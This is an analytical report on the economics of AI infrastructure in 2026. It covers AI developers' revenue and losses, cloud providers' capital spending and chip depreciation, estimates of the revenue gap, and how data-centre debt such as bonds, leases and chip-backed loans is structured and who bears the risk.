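OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's losses are much larger than Anthropic's.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | about $10bn |
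| Operating result without staff pay in shares | $2.5bn profit | $10.9bn loss |
| Operating result with staff pay in shares | $0.6bn loss | about $13.5bn loss |
| Source of the figures | Unaudited accounts filed with the regulator | Press reports of what OpenAI told investors |

Anthropic's adjusted profit also leaves out the donation charge. The OpenAI figures are approximate and come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, which puts staff pay in shares at $2.6 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) calculates the loss from the *Journal*'s profit margins and Bloomberg's revenue figure, so rounding in either one would change it.

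OpenAI is becoming less dependent on new funding relative to its revenue. Its adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue in one quarter, although the total loss grew by $800 million. Its projections have also been unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

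Businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Most of the rest comes from consumers. Advertising is still small, at a rate of about $1 billion a year in August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that its business side had doubled in the third quarter. If business revenue doubled to a little over $5 billion, it was only about 38% of the total in the second quarter, well below the 60% that SemiAnalysis estimated in June. Either the estimate was too high or OpenAI counts business customers differently.

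OpenAI has not published a schedule of its computing commitments. The amounts known in early 2026 were about $280 billion to Microsoft and $300 billion to Oracle. If both were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $58 billion a year, while OpenAI's third-quarter revenue annualises to $40 billion. To keep these costs at 55% of revenue, OpenAI would need about $105 billion a year, or 2.6 times its third-quarter rate. Shorter contracts or commitments to other suppliers would raise the revenue needed.

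OpenAI will therefore need investors for some time. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a public listing until 2027. At that valuation, it could cover a year of losses at the third-quarter rate, about $44 billion, by selling shares worth 3.5% of the company. If its valuation fell by 80%, it would have to sell about 17% to cover the same loss. OpenAI depends much more than Anthropic does on investors' willingness to fund its computing, and that willingness is likely to be lowest when revenue is disappointing.

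SpaceX, which went public in June and raised $75 billion, buys computing for its own models and also sells computing to a competitor, Anthropic, for $15 billion a year. SpaceX therefore has income from its data centres even though only 6.3% of Ramp's customers pay for SpaceX's AI products. But Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with SpaceX's AI business. If Anthropic moves that work to Anthropic Direct, or has to save money, SpaceX will need another buyer for the computing or enough customers of its own to use it.

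## How much revenue does the data-centre investment need?

Cloud providers have to pay for buildings and chips long before their contracts with developers and other customers bring in money. How much those customers must eventually spend depends on the size of the investment, the return investors want and how long the chips generate revenue.

### The size of the investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital expenditure of up to $740 billion in 2026. The hardware news site Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. The table uses figures from the companies' October earnings reports, collected by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

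| Company | Plan for 2026 in January | Plan for 2026 in October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn | $170bn | about $45bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–740bn | over $210bn |

The companies have told investors to expect more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total is likely to reach $1 trillion. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives an expected figure of $300 billion for Alphabet alone.

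Totals that include more companies are higher. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes as much as $88 billion for SpaceX in its total of $828 billion. The research firm TrendForce covers nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese, and forecasts capital spending of $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of that growth comes from higher component prices, which raise spending without adding computing capacity.

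These totals include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of its third-quarter spending, or about 65%. Most of the rest presumably went on warehouses, delivery and other parts of the retail business. AWS also buys servers for ordinary storage and computing. Alphabet says the vast majority of its spending goes on technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments, but Search and YouTube also run on such infrastructure. None of the four companies publishes a figure for AI alone, so $740 billion is an upper limit on their AI spending. If a fifth of it is unrelated to AI, AI has to bring in a fifth less revenue.

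The same four companies and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Leases that have not started yet make up $1.3 trillion, and other orders $1.9 trillion. Alphabet has promised more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year ago, and Meta more than $800 billion. The total mixes orders for next year's equipment with leases that run for 30 years, and it includes energy, parts for Meta's consumer devices and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

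Adding the $3 trillion to the $740 billion would be a mistake, because many of these orders will appear as capital expenditure in later years. The $3 trillion is money the cloud providers will have to pay out. It is separate from the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has promised its suppliers, much of which will go to the cloud providers.

### From one year's spending to a yearly revenue

An investor who buys a chip needs to get the price back before the chip wears out or becomes obsolete, plus a return on the money still tied up in it. The sum works like a mortgage with equal yearly payments:

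yearly capital cost = *K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Here *K* is the sum invested, *r* is the required return and *n* is the useful life in years. If $100 of chips last five years and the required return is 10%, the yearly cost is $26.38.

| Year | Still to recover at the start | Return at 10% | Repaid | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $10.00 | $16.38 | $83.62 |
| 2 | $83.62 | $8.36 | $18.02 | $65.60 |
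| 3 | $65.60 | $6.56 | $19.82 | $45.78 |
| 4 | $45.78 | $4.58 | $21.80 | $23.98 |
| 5 | $23.98 | $2.40 | $23.98 | $0 |

If the four companies spend the full $740 billion, with 60% going on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings and networks that last twenty, the chips will cost $444 billion and the buildings and networks $296 billion. At a 10% cost of capital, that is about $117 billion a year for the chips and $35 billion a year for the buildings and networks, or about $152 billion a year in total.

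Alphabet's spending is close to this mix. It told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years, and 35% on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. With that split, and assuming useful lives of six years for the equipment and 20 for the buildings, the yearly cost is $141 billion.

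Customers have to pay more than the capital cost because their money also covers electricity, engineers, sales staff and research on new models. If half of each dollar is left for capital, customers need to spend $304 billion a year. Half is probably too high, because Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, and that had to cover its suppliers' power, staff and profit. Even less reaches the data centre when customers buy through another software company instead of directly from the developer.

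| Useful life of the chips | Yearly capital cost | Revenue needed if half is left for capital | Revenue needed if 30% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $137bn | $273bn | $456bn |
| 5 years | $152bn | $304bn | $506bn |
| 3 years | $213bn | $427bn | $711bn |

How long the chips last matters more than the required return. Raising the return from 10% to 12% adds about $22 billion to the $304 billion, while cutting the chips' life from five years to three adds $123 billion.

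All these figures cover a single year's investment, and each new year adds to what customers have to pay. The four companies were already investing heavily before 2026. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024. The next table uses the same assumptions as the $304 billion figure and assumes investment of $1 trillion in 2027.

| Year of investment | Amount | Yearly capital cost | Revenue needed to cover this year and earlier ones |
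|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250bn | $51bn | $103bn |
| 2025 | $410bn | $84bn | $271bn |
| 2026 | $740bn | $152bn | $575bn |
| 2027 | $1,000bn | $205bn | $985bn |

Customers would therefore have to pay almost $1 trillion a year by the time the 2027 equipment is running. The chips bought in 2024 would drop out of the calculation around 2029, but the companies would have to replace them to keep the same capacity.

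### How long does a chip earn money?

Chips rarely wear out within three years, but there is a dispute about how long it makes economic sense to run them when Nvidia and others release better ones every year or two.

The big technology companies assume long lives for their servers in their accounts. Alphabet uses six years, and at the start of 2025 Microsoft was using up to six and Meta five and a half. Amazon moved to six years in 2024, then cut some of its servers back to five from January 2025 because AI technology was developing faster. The assumed life has a large effect on reported profits. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and 65% of it goes on servers and networking, it will record about $22 billion a year of depreciation on that equipment over six years, or $43 billion over three. The difference, from one year's purchases alone, is about 13% of Alphabet's annualised third-quarter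 operating profit.

The investor Michael Burry made the best-known case against these figures in November 2025. He argued that companies were buying chips on a product cycle of two to three years but depreciating them over a much longer period, and estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He was betting against Nvidia's shares at the time. Nvidia, which has an even more obvious interest in the answer than Burry, told analysts in response that its customers use four to six years because that is how long they find the chips useful.

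Rental prices are better evidence than either side's statements, because they show what somebody will pay for an older chip. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, found that the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, had fallen from about $8 in early 2023 to about $2. The starting price came from a severe shortage, so the fall is weaker evidence against a six-year life than its size suggests.

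By a rough calculation, $2 an hour is enough to cover the cost of an H100 if customers keep paying it for five years, but not if they stop after three. The calculation assumes that the chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and that customers rent it for 80% of the year. At $2 an hour, it earns about $14,000 a year. Spread over five years at 10%, the capital cost is $10,600 a year, which leaves $3,400 for power, space and staff. Over three years, the capital cost is $16,100 a year, which is more than the chip earns.

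Some evidence also suggests that demand for old chips lasts. In November 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave said that its A100 chips, which date from 2020, were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, it immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave borrows against its chips, so it has good reason to publicise such cases. More recent signs are mixed. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese site that published 许's article, reported at the end of September 2026 that the price of H100s was falling while that of the newer B200 was recovering.

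Owners tend to keep old chips longer when chips are scarce, but replace them sooner when the shortage is of buildings and power. Suppose a hall of old chips earns $10 million a year after electricity. New chips would earn $40 million in the same hall, but they cost $100 million, or $26.4 million a year over five years. That leaves $13.6 million, which is more than the old chips earn, so an owner with only one hall would replace them. An owner with an empty hall next door would put the new chips there and keep the old ones running, since they are already paid for.

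The move to cheaper models helps keep older chips in use, because small models run well on them. But if the price of a token halves, a machine earns half as much unless better software lets it produce twice as many tokens. A three-year lifespan is probably too pessimistic for chips bought in 2023 and 2024, which are still in demand. It is harder to rule out for chips bought in 2026, because they will spend most of their lives competing with a much larger stock of newer chips.

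### Published estimates of the gap

Cahn (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the question famous with *AI's $600B Question*. Cahn started from Nvidia's expected data-centre sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. Cahn then doubled the result to leave the companies that use the chips a 50% gross margin, which gave $600 billion in required revenue. Identifiable AI revenue was then $100 billion at a generous guess, so Cahn estimated a shortfall of $500 billion.

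Cahn's method does not account for the equipment's useful life. It sets each year's purchases against a single year's revenue, which works only if companies buy about the same amount every year. The method also now produces a much larger number. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres. Annualising the data-centre revenue and multiplying it by four gives $1.7 trillion.

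The consulting firm Bain estimated in its *Technology Report 2025* that meeting the demand for AI would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year by 2030. It also estimated that cloud providers can sustain such spending if it is about a quarter of their revenue, which implies $2 trillion of revenue a year. Bain thought the industry would fall $800 billion short of that, even if American companies moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them. Alphabet's capital expenditure is already far above a quarter of its revenue, at 40% in the third quarter of 2026.

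In November 2025, analysts at JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030, around $5 trillion, would require about $650 billion of revenue a year in perpetuity. That is equivalent to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. The return alone would take $500 billion a year, leaving $150 billion for all other costs. If 60% of the $5 trillion went on chips with a five-year life, replacing them would cost $600 billion a year. JPMorgan's figure is therefore low unless the equipment lasts much longer or its owners count replacements separately.

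The most prominent estimate of 2026 is much gloomier. Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centres need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on invested capital. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that Gartner expects the owners to receive at most $3.6 trillion. Gartner concluded that over $3.5 trillion of the spending could be exposed to impairment, meaning that companies would have to reduce the assets' value in their accounts.

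The revenue needed depends heavily on the date by which the investment must be recovered. *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives Gartner's forecast that providers will spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Subtracting that total from the $8.5 trillion leaves about $1.5 trillion for financing and returns, so Gartner seems to require providers to recover all their spending by the end of 2030. But a building finished in 2030 could earn money until 2050.

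The shortfall by the end of 2030 is much smaller if the cost of chips and buildings is spread over their useful lives. With a 12% return, the same split between chips and buildings, and $1.5 trillion spent evenly in each year from 2027, the owners need about $3.6 trillion by then to cover their capital costs, almost exactly what Gartner expects them to receive. If electricity and staff took a fifth of revenue, the owners would need $4.5 trillion, and the shortfall would be about $0.9 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion. The remaining capital cost would fall due after 2030, so the owners would still depend on customers paying for years afterwards.

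Capital spending could also be much higher or lower than any of these forecasts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the evidence on an AI bubble, cites a Goldman Sachs Global Institute model in which yearly AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If investment grows at a steady 16% a year over that period, the assumptions behind the $304 billion give a required revenue of about $2.6 trillion in 2031.

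| Estimate | Investment covered | Main assumptions | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, June 2024 | Nvidia's data-centre sales of $150bn a year | Chips are half the cost; users keep a 50% gross margin | $600bn a year |
| Bain, September 2025 | $500bn a year by 2030 | Capital spending is a quarter of revenue | $2tn a year by 2030 |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | About $5tn through 2030 | 10% return | $650bn a year, indefinitely |
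| Gartner, October 2026 | About $7tn from 2026 to 2030 | Financing costs and a 12% return | $8.5tn in total by 2030 |
| Goldman's spending forecast in the capital-cost formula | $765bn in 2026, rising to $1.6tn in 2031 | 10% return; chips last five years; half of revenue left for capital | $2.6tn in 2031 |

Each firm behind these estimates has a stake in the subject. Sequoia invests in AI companies, Bain and Gartner sell advice to businesses that buy technology, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs earn fees when technology companies raise money. But the estimates differ mostly because of how they account for the lifespan of assets. Cahn and Gartner charge the cost of long-lived assets to a short period, whereas JPMorgan seems to allow little for replacing short-lived ones.

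### What customers pay today

Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses were spending $176.8 billion a year on AI in September. Consumers pay much less. At third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in at most about $27 billion a year outside their business sales, including OpenAI's advertising. Subscriptions to Google's Gemini and other chatbots would add some more.

Businesses and consumers together therefore pay around $200 billion a year. That is about three-quarters of the $271 billion needed to cover the four companies' investment in 2024 and 2025, and about a third of the $575 billion needed once the equipment bought in 2026 is running. In one respect this overstates the four companies' revenue, since part of the $200 billion goes to Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds, which have their own data centres to pay for.

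Payments would have to grow 2.8-fold to reach $575 billion. If they doubled every year, that would take about a year and a half. At 22% a year, the pace implied by October's growth among Ramp's customers, it would take more than five years. By then, the chips bought in 2026 would be at the end of their useful lives.

The cloud providers receive only part of what customers pay. A narrower measure is what businesses spend on renting infrastructure designed for AI, which Gartner (2026) forecast in August would be $42 billion in 2026 and $66 billion in 2027. Even the 2027 figure is less than half of the $152 billion yearly cost of the 2026 investment. But Gartner's figures presumably leave out the computing that Google, Microsoft and Meta use for their own products, which is a large part of the capacity they are building.

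Meta is the extreme case because it has no large cloud business and has to recover most of its investment from advertising. If it invests $145 billion, the upper end of its plan, the yearly capital cost is about $30 billion. If 80 cents of each extra advertising dollar were left to cover that cost, Meta would need $37 billion of extra revenue a year, nearly a fifth of its total revenue in 2025. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" at present, but that it expects to improve its cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year.

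Google's search business shows how hard these internal gains are to measure. Its revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is $6.8 billion more than a year earlier, or about $27 billion at an annual rate. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports from Alphabet's filing that ad clicks rose by 8% and the price per click by 4%, which together account for growth of about 12%. AI could have contributed to both by answering more queries and matching ads to users more precisely.

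Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries for five years. But revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% that analysts expected. Search was growing before the AI boom, so only some of the $27 billion counts as a return on AI. David Wagner, a fund manager quoted by Gerut, pointed to investors' fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise", in which people ask a chatbot instead of searching. If that is happening, part of Google's spending protects revenue it already had, which can be sensible for Google but adds nothing to the revenue available to repay the industry's investment.

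### Cloud growth and the return on capital

Cloud revenue is the strongest evidence that the investment is paying off. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion. Its operating profit rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, an increase of about $30 billion at an annual rate.

Operating profit is calculated after depreciation, so it can go towards tax and the return that investors want. Alphabet's capital expenditure a year earlier was about $24 billion a quarter, or $96 billion a year, and a 10% return on that would be less than $10 billion. Google Cloud appears to have earned three times that, but some of the profit comes from older equipment, software and sales of Google's own chips. Alphabet is also now investing at more than twice the earlier rate, and the depreciation on most of that new spending has not yet appeared in its accounts.

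许 reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the combined return on invested capital of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has fallen from 40% to 25%. This return, the profit the companies make for each dollar put into the business, is the lowest in Goldman's data, which begin in 2016.

A return of 25% is still excellent, and well above the 10% used in the earlier calculations, but it is an average over old and new investments. Suppose a company earns $40 on $100 of capital, then invests another $100, and its return falls to 25%. It now earns $50 on $200, so the new $100 earns only $10. If it had invested $150 instead and its return had still fallen to 25%, it would earn $62.50 on $250, a 15% return on the new money. The actual return on new investment depends on how much capital the five companies added while the average was falling.

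The return looks worse than it is because a half-finished data centre counts as invested capital but has no customers, and the companies have never had so much under construction. The return should recover somewhat if the new sites fill up at current prices, but it may never recover if prices fall before the sites open.

Fitzgerald found that the four largest spenders together generated $62.4 billion of free cash flow over the past year, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before the others', and the company expects to generate cash again in 2028.

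### The case that there is still too little capacity

Many investors and executives think these calculations miss the point, because the cloud providers could sell more computing today if they had it. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, wrote that the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon made clear that demand for AI is "hot" and that spending on it is enormous. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, described Alphabet's difficulty as a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a "nobody wants it" problem.

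Prices and margins support this view. When an industry builds too much, sellers usually cut prices to fill unused capacity, and their margins shrink. Google Cloud's operating margin instead rose to 36.2% in a quarter when its revenue was double that of a year earlier. In the same quarter, Anthropic was still paying a premium for computing at short notice. Microsoft would have spent $5 billion more in 2026 if outside suppliers had delivered capacity on time.

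Amazon's forecast is the most ambitious. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS's revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, nearly doubling, and reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. AWS had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, and 40% growth from even that base would add more than $50 billion in a year. If AWS receives 65% of Amazon's capital spending in 2026, the yearly cost of that investment is about $29 billion, which such growth would comfortably cover. Jassy also says that customers who buy AI buy more ordinary storage and computing as well. Any count of AI spending, including Menlo's, would miss that revenue.

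Companies also build data centres ahead of demand, as railways and telephone companies built their networks. While an industry is growing quickly, this year's revenue will look low next to this year's investment. Customers' payments have grown several-fold in a year, and another year of the same growth would take business spending alone to more than $900 billion.

These are good reasons to expect that customers will use the capacity now coming into service, but weaker reasons for confidence about the capacity that companies are ordering for 2028. Customers have become more careful about what they pay per token, and cloud providers can infer little from a shortage at today's prices about the price at which a much larger supply will sell. Some current demand also depends on investors who fund the developers' research.

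Wang and Chen argue for judging each part of the industry separately. They find the large public infrastructure companies well supported by revenue and high margins, and see more bubble-like pricing in private AI developers, thin-margin application companies and speculative data-centre projects. They wrote in May, before token spending stalled and Alphabet's free cash flow fell to minus $9.1 billion in a quarter. Their distinction still holds for the four largest spenders, which can fall back on advertising, software and retail profits if AI revenue arrives late, whereas a company that borrowed to build a data centre for one or two tenants has only their rent to rely on.

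## Who lent the money, and who loses if revenue falls short?

Lenders now bear part of the risk that AI revenue will fall short. Until 2025, the large cloud companies paid for most of their data centres out of profits, so a shortfall would mainly have hurt their own shareholders. In December 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

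When a borrower fails, a lender's losses depend on its place in the order of repayment. A lender with a claim on particular assets, such as chips, can seize and sell them. Lenders without such a claim divide what remains, and shareholders receive money only after every lender has been repaid.

### From profits to debt

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital projects than their whole business generated in cash.

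| Third quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | about $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |

Meta's free cash flow is from Osmonbekov (2026), *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*, and cash from operations is the sum of the other two columns. Both businesses still bring in enormous amounts of cash, but they invested more than they brought in.

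A company in this position has to use its savings, sell shares or borrow. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These companies, chipmakers and data-centre operators are together borrowing more than the British government.

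The US Federal Reserve's figure is larger because it counts more kinds of company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that borrowing for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. Such borrowing makes up about 31% of this year's bond sales by non-financial American companies with strong credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed includes public bond sales and some sales restricted to large institutions, but leaves out other private placements (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

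Morgan Stanley calculated that the large cloud companies' debt rose from 0.9 times their yearly earnings in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8 times by the middle of 2026, according to 许. That is already above the energy industry's ratio. A company with that ratio could repay all its debt in roughly two years if it stopped investing, so the ratio isn't dangerous in itself. But the bank expects the borrowing to continue. It forecasts that AI infrastructure will cost $3.2 trillion by 2028 and that $1.75 trillion of this, or 55%, will come from credit markets, according to 龙's *资本关键时刻来临？*.

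Between the start of 2026 and August, the extra interest that the strongest cloud companies pay over government bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points, while the average for companies with strong credit ratings didn't change. On $305 billion of new bonds, that adds about $760 million a year in interest, a small sum for these companies. The increase matters more for weaker borrowers.

### Bonds, leases and promises to buy

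The main forms of borrowing differ in who repays the money and where it comes from.

| Form of borrowing | Who borrows | Who is first in the queue | What repayment depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bonds | A cloud provider | Bondholders, ahead of shareholders | All of the company's businesses |
| Borrowing against a lease | A property company | The construction lender | The tenant's rent |
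| Off-balance-sheet vehicle | The vehicle | Its bondholders, ahead of its owners | The user's rent and any guarantee |
| Loan secured on chips | A neocloud | The lender, from customers' payments and then the chips | Customer contracts and chip prices |
| Private credit | A fund that lends the money on | Banks that lent to the fund, ahead of its investors | The loans the fund has made |

A company bond is the simplest form of lending. An Alphabet bondholder has a claim on the whole company, so income from Search and YouTube can repay the debt even if a new data centre is half empty. Oracle's bondholders face more risk because the company has less other income and depends on OpenAI for a large part of its expected sales. Morgan Stanley forecast that Oracle's free cash flow would be close to minus $40 billion in 2027.

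Investors seem to consider Oracle more likely to default than the other large cloud companies, judging by the price of insuring their debt. This insurance, called a credit default swap, pays out if a company fails to repay. In August, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $180,000 a year, according to 龙, while the price for the others was mostly between $30,000 and $80,000. If an insurer expects to recover 40% of the money after a default, these prices imply about a 14% chance that Oracle defaults within five years, compared with 2% to 6% for the others. These percentages overstate the real risk, because insurers also charge for taking it.

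Cloud providers and AI developers lease data centres for many years, often signing before construction has begun. The landlord uses the signed lease to get a loan and repays it from the rent, so the lender relies on the tenant even though the tenant is not the borrower. If an American tenant goes bankrupt, the law caps the landlord's claim for future rent at one to three years' worth, depending on the length of the lease. A lender that counted on 15 years of rent could lose much of its money unless the landlord found another tenant.

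A stronger company can remove some of that risk by guaranteeing the rent. In August 2025, Google agreed to back $3.2 billion of payments that Fluidstack, a neocloud, owed to TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company building data centres. TeraWulf could then borrow more cheaply because its lenders were relying partly on Google. Google received the right to buy shares in TeraWulf.

Companies rarely record leases of this kind as debt when they sign them. Under accounting rules, a company adds a lease to its balance sheet when it gains use of the building, and generally adds an order for chips when the chips arrive. The Fed, the Bank of England and Morgan Stanley have each tried to add up these commitments.

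| Producer and date | Companies | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | Large cloud companies and Nvidia | Purchase commitments and leases that have not started | $1.8tn |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases that have not started, purchase contracts and guarantees | over $3tn |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans | just over $4tn |

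The details of the Bank of England's figure come from *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). None of the totals is a forecast of losses. A company that pays $100 for $100 of chips has lost nothing, and a guarantee may never cost anything. The Fed also counts future payments in full, without discounting them to today's value. At 5% interest, a company needs only $48 today to cover $100 of rent due in 15 years, so the burden is smaller than the total suggests.

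The cloud companies are also borrowing from their suppliers by taking longer to pay them. A construction firm that waits months for its money has in effect made an interest-free loan. In June, Morgan Stanley found about $110 billion of capital expenditure that the cloud companies had recorded but not yet paid for. Oracle's average time to pay its bills had risen by 370% in a year, Meta's by 73% and Microsoft's by 69%.

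### How Meta financed Hyperion

The best-known off-balance-sheet vehicle is the joint venture that owns Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta announced the venture in October 2025 with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Funds that Blue Owl manages own 80% of it, and Meta owns 20%. The buildings and their power and cooling equipment are expected to cost about $27 billion.

Most of the money came from bonds. Beignet Investor, a company that exists only to finance Blue Owl's side of the project, sold about $27 billion of them, which must be repaid by 2049. The bond manager PIMCO was the largest lender and reportedly bought $18 billion of the bonds. Blue Owl's funds also put in about $2.5 billion of their own.

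Meta will rent the campus for four years at first, with options to extend. Four years of rent can't repay a debt that lasts until 2049, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves in that period and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit. As an invented example, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the bondholders were still owed $16 billion, the value of the campus plus Meta's payment would cover the debt, provided the difference was within the limit.

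| Value of the campus when Meta leaves | Meta pays | Total available | Left after repaying the bondholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24bn | – | $24bn | $8bn |
| $12bn | $8bn | $20bn | $4bn |
| $5bn | $15bn | $20bn | $4bn |

The bondholders get their money back in all three cases, as long as Meta can pay. Their risk therefore depends much more on Meta's advertising business than on AI revenue at Hyperion. The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

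The bonds pay 6.58% interest, about a percentage point more than Meta's own long-term bonds paid at the time. On $27 billion, that adds roughly $270 million a year, which the rent ultimately has to cover. In return, Meta can leave at the end of a lease term, and it doesn't record the vehicle's debt as its own because Blue Owl's side controls the vehicle. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed noted that such arrangements let strong companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets".

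If AI demand collapsed, Meta's shareholders would bear most of the loss, because Meta would have to pay rent for a campus it didn't need or pay out on the guarantee. The owners of the joint venture, including Meta, could lose their stakes next. The bondholders would lose money only if Meta could not pay or if the campus lost its value after the guarantee expired.

### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds have much less to offer a lender. A typical neocloud puts its chips and a customer's contract into a subsidiary, which borrows the money. The customer's payments go to the lender first, and the neocloud keeps the rest. If the customer stops paying, the lender can take the chips.

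CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, owed $35.6 billion at the end of June and had $5.5 billion in cash. It borrowed another $4.2 billion in September. Its customers had signed contracts worth $104 billion by the end of June, and they signed another $25 billion soon afterwards. The contracts are worth more than three times the debt, but CoreWeave has to pay for electricity, staff and many more chips before it can collect it all.

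The value of the contracts also depends on who signed them. By September 2025, CoreWeave had contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta. Meta can pay out of its profits, but OpenAI can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

In October 2026, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record, implying a more than 60% chance of default within five years, according to Osmonbekov. Insurers charge more than the losses they expect, so the true probability is probably lower, but investors were clearly worried. CoreWeave replied that lenders distinguish between "speculative capacity" and companies with creditworthy customers and signed contracts.

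If the customer leaves, the lender depends on the price of used chips. Feeley (*Are the Neoclouds Done?*, 2026) argues that chips lose value faster than neoclouds repay the loans. The hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or by roughly a third a year. In the next table, a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with an $80 million loan at 10% interest, and repays it in five equal yearly payments. The table assumes that the chips' resale value falls by 35% a year.

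| End of year | Still owed | Resale value of the chips | Lender's loss if the customer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $66.9m | $65.0m | $1.9m |
| 2 | $52.5m | $42.3m | $10.2m |
| 3 | $36.6m | $27.5m | $9.2m |
| 4 | $19.2m | $17.9m | $1.3m |
| 5 | – | $11.6m | – |

The chips are worth $20 million more than the debt at the start of the loan, but less than the debt for most of its life. The lender loses nothing as long as the customer keeps paying. If the customer leaves at the end of the second year, the lender loses $10.2 million. If many neoclouds fail at the same time and have to sell their chips for half the usual price, the lender loses $31.4 million, or 60% of what it is owed. The assumed 35% fall may be too pessimistic for the next few years, because H100 rents fell from a level reached during a severe shortage.

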